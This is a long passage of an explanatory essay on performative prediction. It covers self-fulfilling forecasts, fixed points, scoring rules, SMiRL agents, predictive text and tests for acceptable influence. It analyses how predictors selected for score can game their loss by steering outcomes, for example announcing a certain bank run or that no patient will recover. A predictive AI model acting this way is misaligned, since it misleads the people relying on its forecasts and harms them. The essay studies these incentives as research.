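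*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation, in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster. The result covers yes-or-no questions and, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, only particular forms of reaction to the prediction.

### Several fixed points

A predictor that always reports a fixed point would be honest, but not necessarily harmless. Depending on how the public reacts to predictions, there may be several honest reports with very different consequences.

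Oesterheld and colleagues return to the bank run. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer one, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9),

which equals *p* at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the paper announces a 10% chance, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 90%, it is equally correct. The table adds a fourth report, which isn't a fixed point.

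| Announced chance of a run | Chance that follows | Expected squared error | Effect of retraining on nearby reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | They return to 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | They move away |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | They return to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | They move to 0.9 |

The calm forecast and the ruinous one have the same expected error, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the calm one. Accuracy does count against 0.6, because under a strictly proper scoring rule the fixed point with the best score is always the lowest or the highest. A predictor that optimises through its influence leaves depositors worse off than either forecast would, because it achieves its lowest loss by announcing that a run is certain.

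The exponential rule breaks the tie in the wrong direction. Its score for an honest report rises with *p*, so the forecast of 90% scores higher than the forecast of 10%. Swapping the labels "run" and "no run" would reverse this, but whoever swapped them would have to know in advance which outcome is worse, and would be using the scoring rule to express a preference about banks.

The prediction that retraining settles on depends on where the predictor starts. If it starts below 60%, it drifts down to 10%, and if it starts above 60%, it drifts up to 90%. A few weeks of alarming headlines in the early training data could therefore determine whether the bank survives. Nothing in this process selects the bank run because it is predictable, so this report calls it influence without manipulation. Hubinger thinks such predictions may be tolerable, but depositors lose their bank in a run whether or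 not manipulation was involved.

### Which training methods settle at fixed points

Two training methods can use the same record of events and move a predictor's report in opposite directions. Suppose the airline predictor announces a 60% chance of collapse, and collapse then follows 56% of the time. A method that corrects the report towards what happened lowers it. A method that tries both 60% and 70% and compares their average losses raises it, because the average loss is 0.248 at 60% and 0.242 at 70%. This second method keeps raising the report until it reaches 100%.

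Treutlein and Hudson classify training methods this way in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Gradient descent on observed outcomes is of the first kind because it holds the recorded outcome fixed, even when it runs online on events that the predictor has influenced. If it converges, it converges to a fixed point. Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, are of the second kind, and so are methods that learn a value for each possible report from experience. Both move toward the best-scoring report. Searching over training settings and keeping whichever had the best accumulated score also brings the incentive back, as the outer procedure in Krueger and colleagues' experiments did.

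The choice of benchmark can make the same difference. In *no-regret learning*, a designer compares the predictor's total score with the best score a rival could have got, and requires the average shortfall to shrink to zero over time. Treutlein and Hudson judge the rival on the outcomes that the predictor's own forecasts produced. If the airline predictor always announces 1, four fifths of the airlines collapse, and its expected loss is 0.20 per question. A rival that announced 0.8 for the same airlines would lose only 0.16. The shortfall stays at 0.04, so the predictor fails the test. In general, a predictor passes only if its forecasting errors average out to zero. Other researchers have judged the rival on the outcomes that the rival's own forecasts would have caused, and under that standard the predictor that announces 1 passes while the honest one fails.

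Prediction markets do well on this analysis because, if each trader has only a small weight in the market price, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point. A trader who can barely move the published forecast has little to gain from the forecast's influence on the outcome, and does best by betting on what will happen.

Treutlein and Hudson also apply the idea inside a trained system. One component might set the report to match the system's model of the world, while another updates the model to account for the report. The two can settle only at a fixed point, where the report and the model agree. They consider such a system safer than one that maximises its score, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points for a purpose. But they warn that the search for a fixed point may itself make outcomes worse, and that a system trained this way might still pursue a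 different objective once in use.

### Whether predictors seek fixed points

Much of this analysis answers questions that forum discussions had left open in 2019. In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company's staff argue about a general-purpose predictor. An intern says that, since people will act on the answers, several different answers may each be correct if announced, and the machine will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm shifts outputs towards past observations rather than choosing, and that the result might be a self-fulfilling prophecy, an endless cycle or aimless wandering. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which someone can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects, much as with the false fault report. Demski wrote afterwards that he didn't stand behind any of the characters,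 and that he meant the ending to suggest that none of them was right.

The mathematician's view fits the later theory best. The endless cycle occurs when *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. Demski's example was fashion, where publicising a trend may make it permanent, as with neckties in business, or may end it.

Another post on the forum had made the intern's case more forcefully. It imagined a predictor with a camera feed from an AI laboratory whose staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects his colleague Alice and asks what she will do. If the predictor predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him, but if it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post argued that training would favour whichever outcome was easier to predict, and that a far more capable system might find a speech that makes its listeners behave in a bizarre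 but highly regular way.

A critic replied with an algorithm that starts with some forecast, simulates a million worlds in which people hear it, moves the forecast 1% of the way towards what happened, and repeats. It can settle at a fixed point with a worse expected score than another that was available, because it never compares the two. The post's author later withdrew the argument. If a model predicts the hostile branch 70% of the time and the friendly one 30% of the time, and each prediction makes itself true, the outcomes will also split 70/30, so training won't shift the probabilities. The model will get better at describing both branches, but being easier to predict won't make a branch more common.

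That stalemate holds only if both predictions always come true. Another commenter considered a predictor that names one outcome, A or B, at random according to its current odds. Naming B always produces B, but naming A produces A only 99% of the time. The share of A then shrinks by 1% in each round of learning, falling from 70% to below 0.5% after about 500 rounds. In this example, the world ends up in its most predictable state, where B almost always happens, even though the predictor treats every event as unaffected by what it says and no step of the learning process rewards it for its influence.

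### The dualist reply

John Maxwell, another participant, doubted that a predictor would search for fixed points at all. He called current learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists", after the philosophy that separates mind from matter. They may process data about themselves, but they don't identify the machine in the data as the one doing the processing. To look for a fixed point, a predictor would have to condition on the answer it is about to give, which it doesn't have until it finishes computing. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end.

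Maxwell compared this with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, and so looks for a different column that will still be true once people have read it. Forecasting doesn't require this extra check. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could explain clearly how a predictor without this check might go wrong.

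One reply was that a network that has to model itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. Training tends to favour simple networks, so it should merge the two copies, and the predictor would then represent the machine in its data as itself. Maxwell answered that most training data isn't about the predictor. He also argued that having a mechanism doesn't imply knowing about it, just as a file-compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. The dispute is about what large networks actually learn, and neither side had experimental evidence.

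A second objection led to more agreement. If developers let the predictor make forecasts about the real world and score it on what happens next, a version that accounts for its own influence will do better than a dualist one, so training should select it. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind, and the objector accepted that a predictor trained only on a fixed record would probably remain dualist. They had assumed different sources of data. But the objector also expected selection by score to produce a predictor that looks for fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring report is usually not a fixed point, so a predictor selected by score would misstate the odds as well as influence them.

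The endless regress also turned out to be avoidable. A commenter imagined a predictor with a crude theory of itself: the box on the desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the box how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer will make this person neglect the files and keep paper copies, which need paperclips, so the theory implies that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling answer. The predictor gives that answer, and it is correct. The predictor doesn't need to simulate itself in detail, and nothing it later observes contradicts the theory. But many other theories would confirm themselves equally well, so the example needs some reason why the predictor would arrive at this one.

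Demski thought the line between searching for a fixed point and reaching one by accident was blurry. He described a person who often asks the predictor what they will do and then tends to do it. The first answers are ordinary forecasts from past behaviour. Following them makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the next forecasts reflect this, and the actions that work best as suggestions gradually become habits. The predictor and the person eventually arrive at a fixed point, even if the predictor has no concept of itself and its training never rewards influence.

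## Cases where making the world more predictable is harmless or good

Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, agree to meet at noon but forget to say where, and they can't reach each other. Each tosses a coin to choose between the café and the station. The four combinations are equally likely, so the friends have a 50% chance of meeting. The outcome has 2 bits of uncertainty, where a bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. A predictor that gives each combination a 25% probability has an expected log loss of 2 bits (1.39 with natural logarithms).

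Now suppose both friends consult the predictor, and it predicts that both will be at the café. Each goes, knowing that the other has read the same forecast. But a forecast that both will stay home would also come true, because neither has a reason to go out alone.

| Forecast | Uncertainty afterwards | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each combination | 2 bits | 50% |
| Both at the café | 0 | 100% |
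| Both at the station | 0 | 100% |
| Both at home | 0 | 0% |

The last three forecasts are all correct and have zero loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the ones that bring the friends together. Myopia doesn't help either, since the whole gain comes from the present question.

As in the bank example, ordinary training could also settle on the café forecast merely because the first forecast leaned toward the café, and the friends would be just as pleased with it.

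### Choosing what to learn from

In active learning, a system chooses which examples people should label for it. Suppose a fruit exporter wants a program to sort mangoes into ripe and unripe by firmness, and the dividing line could be anywhere on the scale. If the program always picks a mango from the middle of the range still in doubt, each taster's label halves that range. After ten labels, about a thousandth of the scale is still in doubt, compared with about a sixth on average if the ten mangoes are picked at random.

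The program's requests change its training distribution, and it makes them because they lower its later loss. This is manipulation in the sense defined earlier, but it is hard to object to. The requests don't affect how ripe the mangoes are, and the exporter gets an accurate sorter with less tasting.

A myopic program, which picks questions for their present score, would miss this benefit. It would avoid the mango in the middle because that mango has the highest expected loss. It would instead ask about mangoes it could already classify, and so score very well while learning almost nothing.

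Active learning also came up in the discussion of Demski's competing hypotheses, one of which gained weight by causing a shutdown that the others didn't expect. A commenter imagined parts of a network competing to bring in training examples on which they would do well, and had trouble seeing this as a flaw rather than an advantage, because a part that does better than the rest must know something about the source of the data that they don't. The commenter saw a problem only if the model had itself created the fact it knew, like someone who writes a story and then wins a trivia contest about it.

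The police software described earlier also affected where its data came from, but it sent officers where it expected the most crime. If it had sent them where its estimates were least certain, two districts with the same crime rate would both have kept getting visits, and the data would probably have shown that their rates were equal.

### Cleaner measurements and clearer questions

A predictor's loss also depends on how well people measure the outcome. Suppose a weather service's temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4, or about two degrees, and the thermometer used to score them adds an unrelated squared error of 1, for a total of 5. If the forecasts help an engineer notice the thermometer's error and replace it with one whose squared error is 0.04, the total falls to 4.04. The weather hasn't changed, and everyone who uses the readings gets more accurate ones.

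Moving the thermometer into a cellar would lower the loss much further than the repair does, because the temperature there hardly varies. If the thermometer were stuck at 15 degrees, its readings could be predicted perfectly. These changes make the readings easier to predict by removing information about the weather, whereas the repair removes only the error.

A clarifying question can reduce uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose someone asks a forecaster whether "the strike" will end by Friday, and is equally likely to mean a rail strike with a 90% chance of ending by then or a dock strike with a 10% chance. The best single answer is 50%, with an expected log loss of 0.69. Asking which strike the person means lowers the expected loss to 0.33 and makes the answer much more useful. But the forecaster could get an even lower loss by steering the person towards a duller question, such as whether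 the strike will end within ten years.

If each output counted as a separate decision, absolute myopia would rule out both the repair and the clarifying question, because their benefits come later. If the developers scored the whole exchange about the strike as one answer, a myopic forecaster could ask for clarification, but it would also have an incentive to change the subject.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

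When several forecasts would each be correct once announced, someone has to choose between them or leave the choice to chance. Alex Mennen's post *When wishful thinking works*, which credits the idea to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, recommends choosing the one with the best expected consequences. In its example, a placebo can cure a patient only if the patient believes it will work, but it can do so even if the patient knows it is a placebo. Whether the patient expects the placebo to work or to fail, the belief will be correct, so the patient may as well expect it to work.

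Under the same rule, the predictor would announce a 10% chance of a run in the earlier bank example, where announcing 10% and announcing 90% were equally accurate. Depositors would gain, and anyone who had bet on the bank's failure would lose money. The predictor would be choosing its influence for a purpose, but this wouldn't be manipulation, because announcing 10% instead of 90% doesn't lower its prediction loss.

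Mennen argues that a person can't choose a belief for its good consequences unless it is a fixed point, even though other beliefs might also have good consequences. People judge the consequences using the beliefs they adopt, so if adopting a belief makes it false, the good results they expect from it are no reason to adopt it.

This answer works for someone choosing what to believe, but not for a predictor that announces one thing and calculates with another. Suppose patients who hear that a pill works with probability *p* recover with probability 0.2 + 0.4*p*. The options are then:

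- the honest forecast, 33%, after which 33% recover
- a forecast of certain recovery, after which 60% recover
- a forecast of no recovery, after which 20% recover

Forecasting that nobody will recover gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.20, compared with 0.22 for the honest forecast and 0.40 for the encouraging one. A predictor selected for its score would therefore leave the most patients ill. The most patients would recover if the software gave them a falsely encouraging forecast, so choosing the best *fixed point* means accepting fewer recoveries to keep the forecast honest.

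Which equilibrium is best can also depend on the player. Suppose Anna values a meeting at the café at 2 points and one at the station at 1, and Ben's preferences are the reverse. Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium. Mennen points out that if one player responds as well as possible and the other chooses the best fixed point, the result is the equilibrium that is best for the chooser. A predictor that chose according to Anna's preferences would always announce the café. If both players choose fixed points, it isn't clear exactly what happens, though Mennen expects an equilibrium that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

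Ordinary training does not choose among fixed points. Demski contrasts it with logical induction, an idealised algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction finds fixed points by exhaustive search, so it could pick the best one, but the search takes an enormous amount of computation. Myopia does not prevent a good fixed point from being chosen, though it does not bring that about.

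A participant in the forum discussion suggested the Black–Scholes formula, which may be a real case from financial markets. Published in 1973, it calculates what an option to buy or sell a share should cost. According to the participant, option prices varied widely until traders had a common formula, then quickly moved towards the prices it gave. Traders could also use the formula to profit from prices that differed from its own, so belief in it wasn't the only reason prices moved. A shared standard makes trading easier, but it also spreads any mistakes it contains. The formula gives too little weight to sudden large falls, and option prices moved away from it after the crash of October 1987.

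### Agents that seek predictable surroundings

In those examples, a forecast makes the world more predictable. In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to make the world more predictable through their actions, with no other reward.

A SMiRL agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met so far in the current episode. Its reward for reaching the next situation is minus the model's log loss on that situation. The program then updates the model, so situations that recur become more familiar and bring higher rewards. The agent can also see the model's current parameters, so it can plan for how its actions will change which situations are familiar.

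In Tetris, blocks fall in random order and pile up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. A low, tidy board recurs often, while a rising pile keeps producing new patterns. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and didn't lose, about as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores declined.

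SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs in scenes from the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal. SMiRL didn't produce a good walking gait on a treadmill until the experimenters added a bonus for novelty, which helped the agent discover steadier ways of moving.

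The influence here is manipulation by design, since training selects actions for making later situations more probable under the agent's own model. It helps in these games because the unpredictable events, such as a rising pile or a fall, are also the ones the player wants to avoid. A myopic agent, which counts only its next reward, would lose much of the benefit. In one maze, an agent pursued by enemies can reach a safe room only by searching for doors that move between episodes. Searching brings unfamiliar sights at first and calm later, so a myopic agent would have no reason to search. Even SMiRL needed an exploration bonus to find the room.

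SMiRL suits some environments much better than others. Berseth and colleagues compared agents by the variety of situations they met, measured as entropy. In one Doom scene, SMiRL lowered entropy by about 43 relative to random actions, while a novelty-seeking agent barely changed it. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL lowered it by only about 3, and the novelty-seeking agent raised it by 17. Little happens in such games unless the player acts, so an agent can keep surprise low without learning anything useful. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

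Developers can add the predictability reward to an ordinary objective instead of using it alone. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tests this in a simulation of energy pricing, adding the SMiRL reward to the main energy reward with a weight of about 0.12. Energy use became more regular than with the main reward alone. Steady demand is useful to grid operators, but people who have to change their habits to produce it may not like doing so, and the measure of regularity does not account for them.

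### The dark room

The worry about agents that do nothing is older in the study of the brain. According to predictive processing theories, the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience. Sun and Firestone object in *The Dark Room Problem* that the surest way to do this is to sit in a dark, silent room, which people find dreadful.

Predicting hunger accurately doesn't by itself give a person in a dark room a reason to leave and eat. The philosopher Colin Klein pointed out that hunger there is easy to predict, because it gets worse until the person dies.

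Another answer is that leaving the room raises errors for a while but reduces them over a lifetime, because exploration improves the person's predictions. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend a version of this answer in which the theory assigns value to information and so balances short-term against long-term error. The SMiRL agent that searches for doors behaves somewhat like this. Sun and Firestone doubt that this explains everything people do, since people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, sometimes for the surprise itself.

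The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, replies that surprise depends on what the creature expects. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the argument as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. If a creature expects to spend only 1% of its time in darkness, each moment in a dark room has a surprise of 4.61 on the logarithmic measure, even if little is happening there. The creature can then reduce its surprise by leaving. The physicist takes animals that live in caves to be creatures that expect the dark.

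*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the variety of what a creature senses, H[S], from its long-run surprise given its model m of the world, H[S|m]. A dark room makes H[S] low, but H[S|m] would also be low there only for a creature adapted to darkness. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* uses the same distinction to answer the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had restated the objection.

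The reply explains why people leave the room, but Sun and Firestone argue that it could explain any behaviour in the same way. For example, it could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare this to Noam Chomsky's criticism of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained unrewarded activities by claiming that people reward themselves for them. The information theorist in Friston and colleagues' conversation raises a similar difficulty. The physicist accepts that the argument is circular and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit survive and are identified as fit because they survive.

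The dispute over brains may never be settled, but the engineering version is clearer. A standard SMiRL agent builds its model afresh in each episode, with no built-in bias towards activity, so it could avoid surprise by staying in a quiet corner. Programmers can change this by filling its memory with chosen situations before it starts. Berseth and colleagues did so with examples of walking, and the agent learned to walk faster and fell less. It behaved well because people had chosen examples that made walking a way to avoid surprise.

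### Plans and legible motion

People often make themselves predictable for someone else's benefit. A bus company publishes a timetable and keeps to it, and a driver signals before turning. A promise such as "I'll be there at five" is a self-fulfilling prediction about oneself.

Roboticists apply the idea to movement. Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups standing side by side. The shortest paths to the two cups look much the same at first, so a person at the table can't tell which cup to leave alone. If the arm swings out early towards the side of its target, its path is slightly longer, but the person can guess the target sooner. Such motion is *legible*, meaning it reveals its goal to someone who doesn't know it. *Predictable* motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict, because someone who knew which cup the robot was reaching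 for might find the early swing surprising.

In this case, the robot's influence lowers the onlooker's prediction error by making the robot's own behaviour more regular. If developers reward the arm for how soon people guess its goal, training selects this influence because it lowers a loss, but making people's behaviour more regular does not lower that loss. It might if the loss measured how well the robot predicted people, because the robot could then reduce the loss by crowding them into a corner of the table.

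Whether a myopic robot would move legibly depends on what counts as one decision. If it chooses a whole reach at once, it can take a longer path to make its goal clear. If it chooses each small movement separately, it has less reason to take the longer path, because the onlooker won't understand the goal until half a second after the movement. Predictability helps rivals as well as friends, so burglars benefit if a night guard always walks the same route.

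### Predictive text

Phone keyboards save typing by suggesting the next words that are most likely according to a language model. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, tested whether such suggestions change what people write. They asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each: four without suggestions, four with three suggested words always visible, and four with suggestions visible only when the model's confidence was high.

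Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so the counts are comparable.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions when confident | Suggestions always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words per caption | 7.93 | 7.53 | 8.31 |
| Unpredictable words per caption | 6.69 | 5.83 | 5.55 |
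| Total words | 14.62 | 13.36 | 13.86 |
| Captions with a typing error | 73 | 27 | 24 |
| Times picked as most helpful | 20 | 101 | 206 |

Constant suggestions removed about one unpredictable word per caption, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.60. Writers may have replaced their own word with a suggested one, such as "man" instead of "hitter", or skipped a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, Arnold and colleagues found at least one place where the keyboard's suggestions could have led to such a skip. Captions written with constant suggestions also seemed to contain fewer colour words, though the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

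With suggestions, the writers made fewer errors, reported less effort and typed faster on average, although the fastest typists benefited least. Their captions gave readers somewhat less detail. The language model had learned from an archive of existing captions, so its suggestions had not been selected for their effect on writers. They influenced writers without manipulating them. Myopia wouldn't prevent this influence, because a suggestion affects the word it predicts. A company could introduce selection by keeping whichever version of its keyboard had the most suggestions accepted.

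Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have an effect of this size. They used a simplified keyboard without automatic correction, and a one-sentence caption is an unusual kind of writing. *Machine-in-the-Loop Rewriting for Creative Image Captioning* (2021) reports a different effect from a tool that suggests new wording for parts of a draft caption. People who used it wrote longer captions with more distinct three-word sequences than people who wrote alone. The suggestions they accepted contained more adjectives, adverbs and nouns than those they rejected.

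Yet GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicted the assisted captions more accurately on average. The experimenters reasonably treated this as a sign of fluency, but text partly written by one language model may simply resemble what another would generate. Writing can become more predictable to a model while its vocabulary becomes more varied, so a lower loss doesn't show that the writing has become dull.

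### A person who follows predictions about himself

Demski's example of a person who asks a predictor what he will do, and then tends to do it, is harder to judge. Suppose he goes running on 60% of evenings and sees friends on the rest. The predictor names the more likely activity. He follows the prediction half the time and otherwise behaves as he used to, so he now runs on 80% of evenings. If this becomes his new habit and the process repeats, the share rises to 90% and then 95%. Between 60% and 95%, the uncertainty about each evening falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29.

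A myopic predictor would contribute to this result, because no single answer needs to aim at it. Demski adds that a predictor that partly anticipated the process might "jump ahead" and give the later answers immediately, so less of the change would come through the person's gradual experience.

The person may be glad of the change. If he used to spend his evenings unable to decide what to do, the forecasts give him a routine. But if he spent 40% of his evenings with friends because those were the evenings they needed company, the routine has replaced a sensible response to circumstances. The figures would be the same in both cases, and also if the likelier activity were heavy drinking. Because the predictor always names the likelier activity, he does the other one less often, even if he values it more.

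### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. The forecast fails because people listen to it. Similarly, a student may pass an exam because her teacher warned her that she would probably fail.

Suppose the student has an 80% chance of failing if she doesn't study harder and a 20% chance if she does, and that she studies harder only when the forecast of failure is 50% or more. The teacher's warning of 80% then helps the student by lowering her chance of failing to 20%, but it raises the forecast's expected squared error to 0.52. If the teacher had written the forecast down and kept it secret, the error would have been only 0.16, but the student would probably have failed.

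Minimizing loss therefore doesn't reward such warnings and may discourage them. A predictor that chose its announcement to minimize its expected error would announce a 50% risk of failing, with an expected error of 0.25. That happens to be just high enough to make her study. But announcing 49% would score almost as well, at 0.256, and she would probably fail. With ordinary retraining, the teacher's software would instead keep switching between 80% and 20%, like the earlier predictor that alternated between 90% and 10%, and only the students who got the 80% warning would study harder.

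People can make the same mistake about a human forecaster. If a warning prevents a disaster, the public may remember only that no disaster happened and ignore the next warning. Officials who foresee this may spend too little on precautions. They may also spend too much, since a politician who predicts an attack and buys weapons can take credit whether or not the attack comes. In other cases, people may appreciate the warning, as when a student passes after a teacher warned them they might fail.

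A conditional forecast avoids some of this. The teacher can say that the student is 80% likely to fail if she carries on as she is and 20% likely if she studies three hours a day. Both figures remain correct after she hears them, and she can see what to do. But she will do only one of the two, so her result can test only one of the forecasts.

### Whether harmless cases add up to lost variety

Even if each of these changes is harmless, together they might make the world too uniform. Suppose a thousand pairs of friends consult the same predictor, and it sends all of them to the café. Every pair meets, but the café is full, and in time the kiosk at the station closes, leaving later pairs with fewer places to meet.

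The predictor could have avoided this by tossing a coin for each pair and announcing the result. Every pair would still meet, and about half would go to each place. Information theory separates the two effects:

total variety = the variety that the forecasts account for + the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known.

An accurate predictor's log loss measures only the remaining uncertainty. This is zero under both policies, but the variety of meeting places is 1 bit with the coin tosses and zero without them. So predictability doesn't require uniformity, and the objection isn't an argument against influence in general. But low loss doesn't preserve variety, and a uniform world may be easier to learn for a predictor trained on everyone's pooled behaviour.

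The objection doesn't apply to a repaired thermometer or a well-chosen mango, because these don't change what people do. It is stronger for predictive text. The model in the caption experiment couldn't see the photographs, so it gave every writer the same suggestions after the same words, and the share of unpredictable words fell from 46% to 40%. If developers trained the next model on these captions, its suggestions might be even less varied, though neither caption study tested this.

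The harm from losing diversity depends on what purpose it served. Drivers lose nothing useful when they all keep to the same side of the road. But suppose a forecasting service tells a hundred farmers which wheat variety will yield most, and they all switch to it. Each farmer gains a few per cent a year, and the service's forecasts improve because it has only one variety to learn about. A fungus that attacks this variety can then destroy the whole region's harvest instead of a few fields.

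## Tests for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable

The friends at the café and the farmers with one wheat variety all became easier to predict, so a fall in loss can't show whether an influence is acceptable. Arguments about such cases usually rely on one of four tests, under which an influence is acceptable if:

- *outcome test*: it leaves the people the predictor serves better off than they would have been without it
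- *incentive test*: neither training nor later selection rewarded the predictor for acting through it
- *consent test*: the people affected know about it and would endorse it
- *authorisation test*: the people who built or run the predictor chose it, and did not leave the choice to the predictor or to chance

Five earlier cases show how the tests differ, once we fill in a few details:

1. *The friends who meet.* A predictor trained to give whichever forecast scores best announces that Anna and Ben will both be at the café, and they meet there.
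2. *The friends kept at home.* The same predictor announces that both will stay at home, and they do.
3. *Predictive policing.* Software fitted to old records sends officers where they have already recorded the most crime, and the new records seem to confirm its forecasts.
4. *The self-defeating warning.* A teacher tells a student that she has an 80% risk of failing, so that she will study, and the risk drops to 20%.
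5. *The person who follows predictions.* A myopic predictor names a man's likelier evening activity, and over time he goes from running on 60% of evenings to running on 95%.

Most people would probably accept the meeting and the warning and object to the lonely day at home and the patrols, but the runner is harder to judge.

### The outcome test

The case where the friends meet passes this test. The case where they are kept at home fails, because without a forecast they would have had an even chance of meeting. The police software also fails, because it concentrates patrols far more than crime rates justify. The warning passes, even though it makes the forecast less accurate. Whether the runner's case passes depends on what his evenings with friends were worth, which the probabilities don't show.

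Even in the easy cases, the judgment depends on what the forecast is compared with. Ben values a meeting at the café at 1 point and one at the station at 2, so tossing coins gave him 0.75 points on average. The café forecast is better for him than no forecast, but worse than the station forecast, which would have been just as accurate.

A designer who wants a predictor to pass the outcome test can't reward accuracy alone. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product's success may reward sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never gives forecasters a reason to act against the interests of the person who asked for the forecast (the principal).

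Suppose a firm asks an employee for the probability *p* that a product will launch successfully, and gives her 1 − (*p* − *y*)² points, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If she announces 20%, she gets 0.36 points for a success and 0.96 for a failure, so she would gain 0.60 points by sabotaging a launch that would have succeeded. If the firm adds a bonus of 1 point for every success, she gets 1.36 points for a success and still gets 0.96 for a failure. One point is the smallest bonus that removes the incentive to sabotage for every forecast, because someone who announced 0% would otherwise gain a full point from failure. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an employee who can't affect the launch still maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

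The requirement is stricter with three outcomes. If they are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the firm, and the employee can change the odds in any way, her payment for the middle outcome must be halfway between the other two. If it were lower, she could gain by replacing the middle outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst, even when the gamble was slightly bad for the firm. If it were higher, she could gain by replacing such a gamble with the middle outcome, even when the gamble was slightly better for the firm. So whatever she has forecast, her payment must rise in a straight line with the firm's benefit, or not vary at all.

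Alignment is also expensive. Shi and colleagues show that in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with *n* forecasters may have to pay roughly *n* times as much as an ordinary one. This makes sense because everyone who could sabotage the launch needs a stake in its success.

Their model concerns forecasters who take some further action after reporting. The same bonus also affects a predictor whose announcement itself influences the outcome. In the bank example, adding 1 point if the bank survives breaks the tie between the two honest forecasts in favour of the calm one. The predictor would score higher still by announcing about a 2% chance of a run, when the real chance would be about 8%. In the pill example, adding 1 point for each recovery means the predictor scores best by announcing that recovery is certain. More patients then recover than after an honest forecast, so this influence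 passes the outcome test, but the forecast is false.

Accuracy and good results also conflict when the predictor recommends an action. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends a plan and is then scored on how well he predicted its result. Suppose the best plan has four equally likely outcomes, while another always fails in the same way. Under a quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best plan and 1 for the failing plan, so the expert recommends the failing plan.

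When an expert recommends a plan to a principal, a scoring rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can provably strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the plan's result, its expected benefit to the principal. Such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, and they can't let him bet against it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a partial way around this limit. If the principal knows that the expected benefits of any two plans differ by at least some amount, she can reward accuracy by less than that amount, so that the reward never changes which plan the expert prefers.

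### When a model stays accurate and harms patients

In medicine, people often judge a predictor by whether it remains accurate in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can't replace the outcome test. In the paper's hypothetical example, radiotherapy has side effects, so a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with good forecasts. Fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

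Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Sixty of the patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model learned to predict a survival rate of 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones.

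| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

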